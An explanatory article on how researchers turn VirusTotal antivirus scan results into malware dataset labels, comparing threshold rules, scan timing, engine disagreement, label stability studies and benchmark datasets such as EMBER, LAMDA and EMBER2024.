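# Labelling malware datasets with multi-engine scanners: scan timing, engine disagreement and measured detector accuracy

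## How scan results from many antivirus engines become malware labels

Malware is software designed to do harm, such as stealing passwords, encrypting files for ransom or taking over the machine it runs on. A malware detector is a program that sorts files into malicious and benign, and a learned detector works out how to do this from examples. Its developers collect many files, label each one malicious or benign, and run a training procedure that adjusts the detector until its answers closely match the labels. Then they test it on other labelled files that were not used in training. Because training and testing both rely on labels, errors in them can make a detector worse and can also make it seem better or worse than it is.

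The most trustworthy label comes from an analyst who takes the file apart and watches it run, but this is slow. Salem, Banescu and Pretschner (2020) analysed by hand 200 of the more than 50,000 apps they used in *Maat*, a study of how to label Android apps. For *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) assembled 356 files known to be malicious or benign, and ran each malicious one in a virtual machine to confirm that it still did damage. Training sets are thousands of times larger. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark dataset, contains 3,238,315 files. At ten minutes a file, which is optimistic, analysts would need about 300 working years to label them all.

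Researchers therefore rely on the judgement of antivirus companies, usually through VirusTotal. The Spanish firm Hispasec launched the service in 2004 with 11 antivirus products, and Google bought it in 2012. It now runs about 70 products on every file users submit. An engine is an antivirus product as it runs inside VirusTotal, and a verdict is an engine's result for one file in one scan, either malicious or not detected.

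### From upload to stored report

When a user uploads a file, VirusTotal computes the file's hash, a short string that identifies its exact contents. If the hash matches a file already in the database, the website offers the earlier result, with its date, as gHacks' *Why it is better to recheck files on Virustotal* describes. Otherwise, VirusTotal sends the file to the engines. According to Zhu and colleagues, some vendors give VirusTotal their engine as a software package, and others provide an online interface that accepts files.

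VirusTotal's *How it works* explains that the results go to the person who submitted the file and to the participating vendors, who use them to improve their products. An upload can therefore change later verdicts, because a vendor whose engine missed the file learns that others caught it and can write a detection for it.

VirusTotal keeps the list of verdicts as a scan report, and anyone with an API key can fetch it by hash. VirusTotal's *Information about files* lists dozens of fields. A dataset's makers need few of them:

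- `first_submission_date`, the day VirusTotal first saw the file. Researchers often use it as the file's date of birth, because malware authors can fake the creation date inside the file.
- `last_analysis_date`, the time of the most recent scan. The gap between this and the first submission date is the label age.
- `last_analysis_results`, each engine's verdict with the detection name it gave, its version and the date of its signatures (the patterns it uses to recognise known malware).
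- `last_analysis_stats`, the totals, among them the detection count: the number of engines that call the file malicious.

In the sample report in that documentation, the scan took place on 14 June 2020, less than two hours after the first submission. The engine ALYac returned the name "Trojan.GenericKDZ.67102", while APEX returned only "Malicious". Acronis, whose signatures were eleven days old, detected nothing. A label taken from this report would have an age of less than two hours.

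When an engine does not flag a file, it may have classified the file as not malicious or given no verdict. Google Threat Intelligence's *File Analyses*, the documentation of a sister service with the same report format, calls the first result "harmless" and the second "undetected". Other categories cover engines that timed out, failed or cannot read that type of file. Most labelling rules count all of these results as non-detections.

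### Why an old report stays old

Salem and colleagues point out that VirusTotal does not rescan its files on a regular schedule. A report stays the same until someone requests a new scan, using either the button on the report page or the API. Fetching the report does not update it. By contrast, ReversingLabs, a commercial competitor, automatically rescans files of special interest 24 hours after they first appear.

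Salem and colleagues rescanned an app that was labelled benign in an Android dataset called *Piggybacking*. Its 2013 scan report showed no detections, but 17 engines flagged it as malicious in 2018, and 10 did six months later. The app was a version of an adware program, software that pushes advertisements at its user, and the dataset's makers had most likely labelled it before any engine flagged it.

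Refreshing reports in bulk is slow. *MH-1M* (Bragança, Kreutz and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset of 1,340,515 Android apps, describes three requests per app: one to see the stored report, a second to order a rescan, and a third, typically 24 hours later, to collect the result. It puts the limit at fewer than 200 apps a day for one API key. At that rate, one key would need more than 18 years to refresh the whole dataset, so a project of this size needs many keys or a contract with VirusTotal. Most researchers also cannot look up scan results from an earlier date, because VirusTotal reserves the history of past scans for enterprise customers. Salem and colleagues tried to get older reports and found that their academic licence did not cover them.

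### Rules for turning a report into a label

Suppose *n* engines return a verdict on a file. Let *v*ᵢ = 1 if engine *i* flags the file as malicious and *v*ᵢ = 0 if it does not. The detection count is then *c* = *v*₁ + … + *v*ₙ. A labelling rule uses these values to assign the file a single label.

The most common rule is a count threshold, which labels a file malicious if *c* ≥ *t*. Salem and colleagues give examples from Android research, including *Piggybacking*, which used *t* = 1, and an evaluation by Pendlebury and colleagues, which used *t* = 4. A low threshold catches new malware that only one vendor has detected, but it also includes every false alarm from a single engine. Raising the threshold removes false alarms but also misses some malware.

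A percentage rule labels a file as malware if the share of engines that flag it, *c*/*n*, is at least *p*. For AMD, another Android dataset, *p* was 50%. Unlike a fixed count, the number of detections required changes when VirusTotal adds or drops engines. However, the label can also depend on whether the researcher includes engines that timed out in *n*.

Some researchers use the results of a few engines they trust and ignore the rest. For the Android dataset Drebin, researchers chose ten engines by reputation, including Kaspersky, McAfee and BitDefender, and labelled an app malicious if at least two of the ten flagged it.

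A weighted vote gives each engine a weight *w*ᵢ and labels the file malicious if *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ reaches a cut-off. The count threshold is the special case where every weight is 1, and the trusted set is the case where the chosen engines have weight 1 and all others 0. A researcher can set the weights by judgement or learn them from files already known to be malicious or benign. *Maat*, a system by Salem and colleagues, learns from a set of labelled apps. It identifies engines that were correct and stable on those apps, then trains a classifier to label apps from their scan reports.

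The last family uses two cut-offs and discards the files between them, called grey-zone files. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file benign if no engine detected it in a scan at least 30 days after first submission, and malicious if five or more engines did. The five had to have no known relationship, such as a shared licence or a common owner. The remaining labels should contain fewer errors, but engines disagree on the discarded files, which may well be hard for a detector too.

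A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose someone submits an installer containing a password stealer to VirusTotal on day 1. Of 70 engines, 64 return a verdict and three flag the file as malicious, including one from a researcher's trusted set of ten. In a rescan on day 60, 66 engines return a verdict and 24 flag it, including five from the trusted set. The weighted vote in the table gives each trusted engine a weight of 3 and every other engine a weight of 1, with a cut-off of 10.

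| Rule | Scan on day 1 | Scan on day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 engine | malicious (3) | malicious (24) |
| At least 4 engines | benign (3) | malicious (24) |
| At least 50% of engines | benign (4.7%) | benign (36.4%) |
| At least 2 of 10 trusted engines | benign (1) | malicious (5) |
| Weighted vote, cut-off 10 | benign (5) | malicious (34) |
| 0 is benign, 5 or more malicious, the rest discarded | discarded (3) | malicious (24) |

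The file is the same on both days. On day 1 it is malicious, benign or excluded from the dataset, depending on the rule, and by day 60 four of the six rules give a different result. The 50% rule is wrong on both days. The dates in the table are scan dates, so without the rescan, a researcher who downloaded the report on day 60, or five years later, would still have seen the day 1 results.

Labels can also change from malicious to benign. If two engines flag a harmless program and their vendors later correct the mistake, a rule with *t* = 1 labels the program malicious based on the early scan and benign based on the late one.

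### Engines can disagree without a fault

Engines disagree partly because they detect malware in different ways. Signatures match threats that a vendor already knows. Heuristics, which are rules of thumb about suspicious traits, and machine learning try to catch new threats, and they catch them earlier but raise more false alarms. One common heuristic concerns packers, tools that compress or disguise a program's code. *Man, Myth, Malware and Multi-Scanning* (Harley and Canto, 2011) notes that even packers built for malware are sometimes used on legitimate software. An engine that flags every file with such a packer will therefore flag some legitimate programs, but an engine that doesn't will seem to detect less malware by comparison.

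Vendors also configure their engines specifically for VirusTotal. According to VirusTotal, they often use stronger heuristics or signatures still in testing, so an engine may behave differently from the commercial product of the same name. OPSWAT, which sells its own scanner, reports the vendor as saying that BitDefender Theta is not for sale and is a machine-learning version run on VirusTotal only to collect data. A vendor may also hide a detection that its customers have, because malware authors use public scanners to check whether their malware is detected. *VirusTotal tips, tricks and myths* (Abrams, 2017) gives this as one reason why a missing detection proves little.

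More time or better engineering would narrow these differences, but less so for software that is unpleasant without being clearly criminal. Vendors call such programs potentially unwanted applications, which include adware, browser toolbars and similar nuisances. ESET, the company Harley worked with, has another category for legitimate tools that malware may misuse. Each vendor decides whether to flag them.

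Abrams gives the example of rabbit.exe, a joke program that only shows a message box and announces loudly through the speakers that the user is watching pornography. Of 36 engines, 16 detected it. Some of their names for it contained the word "Joke", while others indicated downloaders and nasty trojans. Abrams holds that detecting the program and ignoring it are both valid, so a competent tester would drop it from the test. But a dataset that labels a file as malware when at least 1, 4 or 10 engines detect it would include rabbit.exe as malware.

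Another of Abrams's files had 4 detections out of 57, mostly under adware names, and 18 a year later. It contacted addresses that had hosted real malware, so a tester could defend calling it malicious. The adware app from *Piggybacking* is similar. In 2019, 10 engines flagged it, but Kaspersky, McAfee and Microsoft did not. *Piggybacking*'s own rule would have labelled it malicious and AMD's would not, and it is hard to call either label a mistake. Whether files like these are malicious depends partly on the definition, and a dataset labelled by counting verdicts inherits the vendors' mix of definitions. The detection names would help to separate adware from the rest, but counting verdicts ignores them.

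### What VirusTotal says about its counts

VirusTotal describes itself as an aggregator and says it can help detect malicious content and identify false positives, which are harmless items that one or more engines flag. VirusTotal's *I am experiencing a false positive* adds that the company produces no verdicts of its own and cannot remove a vendor's detection. It first advises anyone with a wrongly flagged file to request a new scan, since the vendor may already have corrected the error. Makers of datasets could also rescan their files for this reason.

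VirusTotal (2007) warned in a post that it had not designed its service for comparing antivirus products, and it republished the post in 2012 because people kept making such comparisons. The engines it runs are command-line versions that lack the desktop product's behavioural monitoring. Some come from products that protect a company's network, where heuristics can be more aggressive because fewer people notice a false alarm.

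That advice is against ranking engines, which is a different use from labelling a dataset. Harley and Canto discuss a use closer to labelling. They list initial classification of samples among the uses VirusTotal recognises, but object to treating the scan as the final check. When several engines identify a file as known malware, the engines are probably right, though vendors have sometimes copied one another's false positives. A single detection may come from a vendor that detected the malware before others did, or it may be a false alarm. If no engine detects the file, the verdict is "not proven". Harley and Canto also describe a ranking in which an organisation collected suspicious files and used the engines' own detections to decide which were malware. The engines most prone to false alarms were the most likely to score well. A learned detector tested against labels with *t* = 1 could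 also gain from false alarms in this way.

VirusTotal's file records now include a field called `threat_verdict`, with values from unknown to malicious. A label taken directly from this field is probably not independent of the antivirus engines, because the severity data that accompany the verdict include the number of antivirus detections.

### How researchers score a detector

The detection rate, also called the true positive rate or recall, is the share of malicious files that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign files that it flags. Most detectors give each file a score, and the user picks a cut-off above which a file counts as malicious. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates. A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every cut-off. A good detector's curve rises steeply near the left edge, where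 the false positive rate is low.

Precision is the share of flagged files that really are malicious, and a precision-recall curve plots it against the detection rate. Unlike the detection rate and the false positive rate, precision depends on what share of the test files are malicious. A detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% has a precision of 99% on a test set that is half malicious, as in EMBER2024. Its precision falls to about 90% with about ten benign files for each malicious one, as in MH-1M, and to 49% when one file in a hundred is malicious.

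All of these measures require knowing which files are malicious. In practice, the researcher counts how often the detector agrees with the labels. Suppose a detector flags the installer with the password stealer. With a threshold of 4, the researcher records a false positive if the labels come from the scan on day 1, and a correct detection if they come from the scan on day 60.

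## Surveys of the labelling rules that papers and datasets use

Zhu and colleagues counted how often researchers use each kind of rule. They searched Google Scholar for the word "VirusTotal" and kept 115 peer-reviewed conference papers that they considered high-quality, published between 2008 and 2018. Of these, 84 came from security conferences. Windows programs were the most common subject, but some papers covered Android apps, PDF files or web addresses.

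Zhu and colleagues found that 22 of the 115 papers did not clearly explain how the researchers had turned VirusTotal's results into labels. They sorted the other 93 by method. Some papers fit more than one category, so the counts add up to more than 93.

| Method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Count threshold, *t* = 1 | 50 |
| Count threshold, *t* = 2 to 4 | 9 |
| Count threshold, *t* = 5 or more | 15 |
| Percentage rule, below 50% | 4 |
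| Percentage rule, 50% or more | 4 |
| A few trusted engines | 10 |
| Engine results used directly, without a combined label | 10 |

More than half of the 93 papers used *t* = 1, under which a single detection is enough to label a file malicious and only files with no detections can count as benign. Very high thresholds were rare, and only two papers used *t* = 40.

The researchers who trusted a few engines gave no clear criterion for choosing them, and their choices differed. One paper relied on five engines, only two of which were among the ten chosen for Drebin. Most of the papers in the last row used the results for other purposes, such as comparing their own detector with the engines or testing whether disguised malware could get past them.

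Zhu and colleagues also found that in 104 of the 115 papers, the researchers read a single snapshot of the results and did not consider that the verdicts might change. In the other 11, some researchers waited before reading the labels, for periods ranging from ten days to more than two years. Others submitted their files several times and compared the results. The paper with the longest wait was also one of the two with *t* = 40.

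Some of the 104 papers that took a single snapshot and ignored changes in the verdicts may still have had mature labels, because a snapshot can be taken late. For example, a researcher who studied malware from 2012 using a 2018 scan had verdicts that reflected six years of engine updates. The survey also doesn't show how many labels were wrong under any of these rules, because it records what researchers did and not what their files were. To study how verdicts change, Zhu and colleagues then scanned more than 14,000 files daily.

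### Benchmarks for Windows programs

A benchmark's labelling rule affects more research than a single paper's rule, because everyone who uses the dataset inherits it. *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (2026), for instance, still uses the 2018 version of EMBER, a dataset of Windows programs.

Anderson and Roth (2018) described the first version of EMBER, which has 400,000 malicious, 400,000 benign and 300,000 unlabelled files. They labelled a file benign only if no engine detected it at the time of collection, and malicious only if more than 40 did. A file with 1 to 40 detections could get neither label, which excludes almost every isolated false alarm but also malware that only 10 or 30 engines recognise. Anderson and Roth acknowledged this effect and called EMBER a "relatively 'easy' dataset".

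VTFeed, a later collection, uses nearly the same rule. According to *RS-Del* (2023), a study of detectors that can withstand small edits to a file, VTFeed's makers sampled VirusTotal's live feed for two weeks in 2020. They labelled files malicious if at least 40 of 68 engines flagged them and benign if none did, and excluded the rest.

Both datasets use labels from the time of collection. The benign labels are at greater risk of being wrong, because a program with no detections may be too new for the engines to recognise, whereas one that more than 40 engines already flag is unlikely to turn out harmless.

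Corlătescu, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *EMBERSim*, give some idea of the size of this problem. They queried VirusTotal again about the files in the 2018 version of EMBER and ran the results through AVClass, a tool that condenses the engines' detection names into standard tags such as "worm" or "ransomware". None of the 400,000 files labelled benign had a tag in the original data, but 21,208 of them (5.3%) had one in the new results. This is not the share of wrong labels, because a file can get a tag with far fewer than 40 detections. Corlătescu and colleagues attribute such changes partly to adware and similar software, on which vendors disagree. But EMBER labels a file benign only if no engine detects it, so many of these files would probably lose their benign label if the dataset were rebuilt today.

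Harang and Rudd (2020), in *SOREL-20M*, criticised EMBER for deriving its single label from a simple threshold and for leaving detectors almost no room to improve. A baseline detector reached an AUC (area under the ROC curve) above 0.999. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random malicious file higher than a random benign one.

Harang and Rudd's own dataset holds nearly 20 million files from the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs. The labels come from "multiple sources", and the companies developed and checked them internally. The labels may well be better than EMBER's, but nobody outside the companies can reconstruct them, because Harang and Rudd give no threshold or other formula. They supply detection counts from the time of collection, so users can compare the labels with the engines' votes.

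*BODMAS* (Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues, 2021) has the same drawback, because labels from a security company's database are not necessarily independent of the antivirus engines. The dataset contains 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign programs from one company's internal database, and the paper does not state a detection threshold. VirusTotal supplied the date on which each file first appeared. To assign family labels, which group malware by lineage, the company mostly used scripts that analyse the verdicts of several antivirus vendors. Its analysts examined about 1% of the malware by hand.

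Yang and colleagues also found that 8,417 files in EMBER were labelled as a malware family called "high". The label appears to come from the detection name "Malicious (High Confidence)", from which a program wrongly extracted "high" as the family name.

### Benchmarks for Android apps

Drebin's creators labelled an app as malware if at least two of ten trusted engines flagged it. They then removed apps labelled as adware, because they saw adware as lying between malware and benign software. Apps flagged by only one engine stayed in the dataset as benign.

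Later Android datasets draw heavily on AndroZoo, a research archive of more than 25 million apps that stores a VirusTotal detection count for each. Two that appear often in recent work are APIGraph, which covers 2012 to 2018, and Transcendent, which covers 2014 to 2018. Transcendent shares its name with a method from *Transcending Transcend* (2020) that sets aside files a detector is likely to misjudge so that experts can examine them. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) gives the thresholds as *t* = 15 for APIGraph and *t* = 4 for Transcendent, and treats apps with at least one detection but fewer than *t* as excluded.

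Transcendent sampled its 2014–2016 apps in mid-2017 and its 2017–2018 apps in early 2019. An app built in January 2014 could therefore have had more than three years to collect detections, while one built in December 2018 had a few months at most. In such a dataset, a detector may seem to get worse on newer apps partly because their labels are less mature.

*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) labels just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, with none from 2015. It uses the detection counts stored in AndroZoo, treating apps with no detections as benign and apps with four or more as malicious, and discarding those with one to three. Each label is therefore as old as the scan behind the stored count. The team aimed for 50,000 malicious apps a year but could not find enough for 2017, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Old counts may partly explain the shortages from 2023 to 2025, though they would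 not explain the one in 2017. If an app had two detections when it was scanned soon after release, and nobody has updated its count, it is discarded however many engines flag it now.

For MH-1M, Bragança and colleagues tried to avoid old scan reports. Their earlier software used only stored results, and many apps had not been scanned for several years. The newer version requests a new scan of any app last scanned before a date the user chooses. They label an app malicious if at least four engines detect it. The 119,094 malicious and 1,221,421 benign apps make up the whole dataset, so apps with one to three detections seem to count as benign.

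Bragança and colleagues chose *t* = 4 by experiment. In earlier work they had built eight versions of a dataset, with thresholds from 1 to 8, and trained a detector on each to find the threshold with the best overall performance. Higher thresholds made the labels more trustworthy but reduced the detection rate considerably. They appear to have scored each detector against the labels of its own version. If so, the best-scoring threshold is the one whose labels a detector can most easily reproduce, and those labels may not be the most accurate.

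### The benchmark rules side by side

In the table, "at collection" means that the label reflects the scan available when the makers gathered the file, with no minimum wait.

| Dataset | Malicious | Benign | Grey zone | Label age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | at least 2 of 10 chosen engines | 0 or 1 of the 10 | none, but adware removed | not stated |
| EMBER (2017 version) | more than 40 detections | 0 | 1 to 40 | at collection |
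| VTFeed | 40 or more of 68 engines | 0 | 1 to 39 | at collection |
| SOREL-20M | internal company label | internal company label | not stated | not stated; detection counts at collection |
| BODMAS | internal company database | internal company database | not stated | not stated |
| APIGraph | 15 or more | 0 | 1 to 14 | not stated |
| Transcendent | 4 or more | 0 | 1 to 3 | from a few months at most to over three years at most, depending on the app |
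| LAMDA | 4 or more | 0 | 1 to 3 | that of AndroZoo's stored count |
| MH-1M | 4 or more | apparently 0 to 3 | apparently none | rescan if the last scan predates a chosen date |
| EMBER2024 | 5 or more unrelated engines | 0 | everything else | at least 30 days for benign files, no minimum for malicious ones |

None of these datasets uses *t* = 1 across all engines, which was the most common rule in the survey by Zhu and colleagues. Practice may have changed since 2018, or people who build benchmarks may just be more careful.

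The rows differ in which files they count as malware. An app with three detections would be labelled benign in MH-1M and excluded from LAMDA. An app with ten would be labelled malicious in both but excluded from APIGraph. Detection rates on different datasets therefore can't be compared directly, even if all the labels are correct.

The grey zone can also be large. Chow and colleagues report that a threshold of 4, which LAMDA also uses, excludes over 56% of the AndroZoo apps that have at least one detection.

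### How EMBER2024's makers label a file

EMBER2024 is the only dataset in the table with a minimum label age. Joyce and colleagues describe their procedure in enough detail to follow step by step.

1. Every day from 24 September 2023 to 14 December 2024, they identified files that users had submitted to VirusTotal for the first time that day.
2. They downloaded each file's scan report within 24 hours of its first submission.
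3. They queried VirusTotal about the file again at least 90 days after its first submission.
4. If they suspected that a file was benign, they made sure that it had a scan at least 30 days after its first submission, and ordered a rescan themselves if necessary.
5. They labelled the file from its most recent scan. It was benign if no engine detected it, and malicious if at least five engines with no known relationship did. They discarded all other files.
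6. They sorted each week's files by type and label and drew from them at random until they reached a fixed quota, skipping near-duplicates. For 32-bit Windows programs, the weekly quota was 15,000 malicious and 15,000 benign files.

They used the early report in step 2 to identify malware that no engine had detected at first, and put it in a separate test set.

The condition in step 5 about unrelated engines guards against counting one verdict several times. Suppose six engines flag a file, but three of them run the same licensed technology. At most four of the six are unrelated, so the file does not qualify as malicious, although it would under a plain threshold of 5.

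The researchers wait 90 days before reading a report again, and the scan in that report must be at least 30 days old. Both rules are necessary because reading a report does not update it.

Suppose users first submit two harmless-looking files on 1 March, and researchers collect the reports on 1 June, 92 days later. Nobody has rescanned the first file, so its only report is from 1 March. A label based on that report would have an age of zero, so the researchers must request a rescan. Another user rescanned the second file on 10 April, and no engine detected it. That report dates from 40 days after the file's first submission, which is enough for a benign label.

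A benign label in EMBER2024 can rest on a scan from day 30, even though the researchers collected the result on day 90 or later. Joyce and colleagues illustrate their format with an invented record in which the last scan came about 37 days after first submission. The longer wait still gives other users time to request rescans that the researchers would otherwise have to order.

The likely reason for forcing a rescan only for suspected benign files is that early scans are better evidence of malice than of innocence. Five unrelated detections on the first day are already a positive finding, and more engines will often detect the file later. If there are no detections on the first day, the file could be harmless or the vendors may not have seen it yet, and only a later scan can help to tell which. Limiting the rescans also saves many requests to VirusTotal.

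This choice can leave files mislabelled or wrongly discarded. If six unrelated engines wrongly flag a new installer and their vendors correct the mistake a week later, the installer keeps its malicious label unless someone rescans it. Malware with two detections on the first day is discarded, even if 30 engines would now detect it, unless the researchers count it as suspected benign or another user rescans it. The dataset records the dates of each file's first submission and last scan, so its users can calculate the label age and drop files with immature labels.

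### An audit of 42 Android datasets

Chow and colleagues proposed five recommendations for Android datasets and checked how closely existing datasets follow them. They started with papers that cite Drebin or Malgenome, another early malware collection, and kept those from four leading security conferences. They added the top 100 Google Scholar results for "Android Malware Detection" and then followed citations of each dataset they found. In total, they reviewed 527 papers and identified 42 datasets.

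Only one of the five recommendations, to use *t* = 2, concerns labels. The others are to date apps by when they appeared in a market, to test detectors on several time-based splits of the data, to take malicious and benign apps from the same market, and to use a statistically representative number of apps. The paper's figure of 95% is the share of datasets that break at least three of the five recommendations (40 of 42), which a dataset can do even if all its labels are correct.

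Chow and colleagues found that 7 datasets label samples with a threshold of *t* = 2, 20 use a higher threshold or mix several methods, and 12 rely on other criteria. Their scheme has no separate category for *t* = 1, although the audit includes *Piggybacking*, which used that rule.

Even careful researchers get little guidance on which threshold to use. Chow and colleagues note that the APIGraph and Transcendent datasets both follow the advice in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), in which Arp and colleagues describe common mistakes in such research and demonstrate their effects. Yet one dataset uses a threshold of 15 and the other uses 4.

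The main argument for *t* = 2 is that a high threshold removes apps that few engines detect, so the remaining malware no longer resembles the malware in circulation. Chow and colleagues want the lowest threshold that still gives reasonably stable labels, and they take 2 from Zhu and colleagues. Someone who cares most about avoiding false alarms could reasonably use 4 or 5, as LAMDA and EMBER2024 do, but the audit would count that as a violation. The two datasets that did best in the audit, Transcendent and the one from the evaluation by Pendlebury and colleagues, both use *t* = 4.

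## Repeated scans of the same files, and how long to wait

Zhu and colleagues chose files that were new to VirusTotal so that they could see verdicts change from the first day. They sampled 14,423 Windows programs that users first submitted on 31 August 2018. By design, about half (7,197) had at least one detection that day and the others had none. The researchers requested a rescan of every file every day until 30 September 2019 and collected the reports. They lost 18 of the 396 days to power cuts, server failures and similar problems. The reports contained verdicts from 78 engines. The analysis excludes nine engines that joined VirusTotal during the study and four that left, which leaves 65 engines and about 342 million verdicts.

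Nobody had established what these files really were, so the daily scans show how often verdicts and labels change, but not how often they are right.

### How often an engine changes its verdict

A flip is a change in one engine's verdict on a file between two consecutive scans. For example, an engine that scans a file once a day for ten days might give the verdicts 0010001111, where 1 means malicious and 0 means not detected. This row has three flips. The engine labelled the file malicious on day 3 and changed back on day 4, which looks like a glitch. It labelled the file malicious again on day 7 and kept that verdict, as would happen if the vendor had learned to recognise the file.

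Zhu and colleagues use the term "hazard flips" for the two flips in such a glitch, after "hazard" in electronics, which means a brief fluctuation in a circuit's output. Glitches can follow one another. Over 14 days in November 2018, the AegisLab engine's verdicts on one file were 00010101010010, which contains ten flips, all of them hazard flips.

Of the 2,571,809 flips, 1,760,484 (68%) were hazard flips. More than 90% of glitches lasted one day, and the longest lasted 19 days. A reader can't tell from a single report whether a verdict is a glitch or will last. The researchers advise submitting a file on three consecutive days, which is enough to expose a one-day glitch.

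Only 1,352 files (9%) had no flips, and no engine ever flagged any of them. The other files averaged 196 flips each, although nearly half of all files had fewer than ten. Three engines (AegisLab, F-Secure and VIPRE) produced more than a third of all flips.

Each report includes an engine's version and the date of its last update, so the researchers could look for the causes of a flip by comparing the scans just before and after it.

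- In 67% of flips, the engine had received an update between the scans. Usually its version number stayed the same, so the vendor had changed what the engine recognised without releasing a new version.
- In 3%, the cause was probably an uneven update. VirusTotal runs several copies of each engine on different machines, and one day's scan may use an older copy than the scan of the day before.
- In 15%, the engine had the same version and the same update date in both scans, and still gave different verdicts. Zhu and colleagues have no good explanation for these.
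- In the remaining 15%, the reports lacked the version or the date.

When some copies of an engine are updated and others are not, the verdicts on many files can change at once. On day 175, the engine CrowdStrike briefly changed its verdict on 3,739 files, a quarter of the collection. For most of these files, the scan that day used a copy last updated in 2019, while the scans on the days before and after used one last updated in 2018.

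A shorter test on 2,071 new Android apps, scanned daily for 46 days, gave similar results with fewer changes. It recorded 16,453 flips, about eight per app, and 61% of them were hazard flips. About 60% of the apps had no flips. Microsoft's engine produced 41% of all flips, though it was not among the three engines that changed most often on Windows programs.

### When a flip changes the label

Most flips don't change a label set by a count threshold. If the threshold is *t* detections and one engine flips at a time, the label changes only when the count rises from *t* − 1 to *t* or falls from *t* to *t* − 1. A file with about 30 detections can gain and lose detections all year and still be labelled malicious under a threshold of 5.

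Zhu and colleagues counted how many files had both labels at some point in the 396 days.

| Threshold | Always benign | Always malicious | Changed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 1 | 9.4% | 49.0% | 41.6% |
| *t* = 2 | 48.4% | 48.6% | 3.1% |
| *t* = 40 | 53.3% | 16.4% | 30.2% |

At *t* = 1, a glitch in any one of the 65 engines can change a label. Of the files with no detections on the first day, 81% had at least one later. Removing the hazard flips cut the share of files whose label changed from 41.6% to 14.3%. Requiring a second engine to agree had a larger effect, because two engines rarely make the same brief mistake about the same file.

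The result for *t* = 1 also matters for benchmarks with much higher malware thresholds. EMBER, LAMDA, EMBER2024 and others label a file benign only if it has no detections, so the boundary of their benign class is *t* = 1, the least stable threshold. A harmless program falls into the grey zone if even one engine wrongly flags it, so which harmless programs enter the dataset depends partly on the day of the scan.

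Labels became unstable again at high thresholds. The share of files whose label changed stayed below 10% for thresholds from 2 to 31, but reached 45% at *t* = 50. Detection counts for widely recognised malware often lie in this high range, so a few flips can move a file across the threshold. New malware may also need time to reach 40 detections. EMBER's 2017 version and VTFeed apply a similar cut-off at the time of collection, so scanning the same files a few months later would probably have produced noticeably different malicious classes.

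A small set of trusted engines also gave steady labels. Zhu and colleagues took nine engines that earlier papers had singled out and labelled a file malicious if any of them flagged it. Under this rule, only 1.8% of files ever changed label.

### Late detection in VirusTotal's full feed

The daily scans cover files from a single day, half of them chosen because an engine had flagged them. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) uses the service's live feed, which covers everything people upload. The team recorded the feed for a year from December 2020 and collected 328 million reports on 235 million files. For the first 11 months they had room to store only reports with at least one detection, but in the last month they kept every report.

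In that last month, 53% of new files had no detections in their first scan, and 41% had at least four. The files with no detections included both harmless files and malware that no engine recognised yet. To find some of this malware, the researchers searched the whole year for new files that had no detections in their first report and at least four in their last. They found 600,000, or 0.3% of all new files, after excluding 37,000 that went from none to at least four within five minutes.

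This figure is a lower limit, as van Liebergen and colleagues acknowledge. They had only one report for 82% of the files, so malware that went undetected on its first day and was never resubmitted is not among the 600,000, even if engines would detect it now. The 0.3% is also a share of all new files, including harmless ones, so the share of malware that engines miss at first must be higher. That share varies widely between families. In sagent, a family of malicious Office macros that download other malware, 9.3% of files had no detections at first. PDF files made up 11% of the late detections but less than 5% of the feed.

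The median time from the first submission to a report with at least four detections was 7 days, and the mean was 23.8 days. The much higher mean indicates that a minority of files took much longer than the rest. These times depend on when somebody requested a new scan, so the engines may have been able to detect a file well before a report showed it.

### Rising and falling detection counts

Starting from files that others have already identified as malware avoids part of this problem. *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (Haq, Abhishta and colleagues, 2024) took 1,500 recent files from MalwareBazaar, where security researchers share malware, and downloaded their VirusTotal reports every day for 90 days. On average, 64% of engines flagged a file on the first day. This rose to almost 69% within 30 days and then stayed nearly constant.

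The study's design weakens this as evidence that labels mature in a month. The files had reached MalwareBazaar between 10 and 17 November 2023, and the daily downloads began on 21 November, so the engines had already had at least four days to react and the steepest part of the rise may have been over. Haq and colleagues also describe downloading reports, not ordering rescans. They write that VirusTotal regularly reanalyses files, but Salem and colleagues found that it does not do so on a schedule. If other users stopped rescanning these files after a few weeks, the curve would flatten even if the engines were still improving.

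With about 75 engines in each report, 64% is around 48 detections, so the average file was far above any low threshold from the start. However, detection rates differed greatly between malware families. In a bigger collection of 635,478 files from the same site, only 39% of engines on average flagged files from the sload family. A rule that requires detection by half of the engines would label many of those files benign. More engines tended to flag a sload file when more time had passed between its first submission and its latest scan, but this gap made no visible difference for another family, valyria.

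Detection counts can also fall over several years. Haque and colleagues compared the counts stored in AndroZoo with those in VirusTotal's current reports for all 369,906 malicious apps in LAMDA. The table gives four of the years and the total.

| Year | Malicious apps | More detections now | Fewer | Same | Now benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 44,383 | 91.1% | 1.0% | 7.8% | 0.05% |
| 2017 | 21,359 | 36.4% | 48.2% | 10.3% | 5.2% |
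| 2018 | 39,350 | 44.6% | 39.0% | 13.2% | 3.2% |
| 2022 | 41,648 | 25.1% | 8.7% | 66.2% | 0.01% |
| All years | 369,906 | 53.0% | 15.9% | 30.3% | 0.8% |

Only 2,985 apps went from malicious to benign, and nearly four in five of those were from 2017 or 2018. But almost 59,000 others lost detections without becoming benign. A vendor may have corrected a false alarm, which would make the lower count the better one. It may also have dropped an old signature, so that its engine no longer recognises malware it used to catch. Or the engine may have left VirusTotal. Salem and colleagues point out that changes in the set of engines alter labels under any fixed threshold, even if no vendor changes its verdict. A later scan therefore can't be treated simply as a more mature version of an earlier one, because some of the engines are different.

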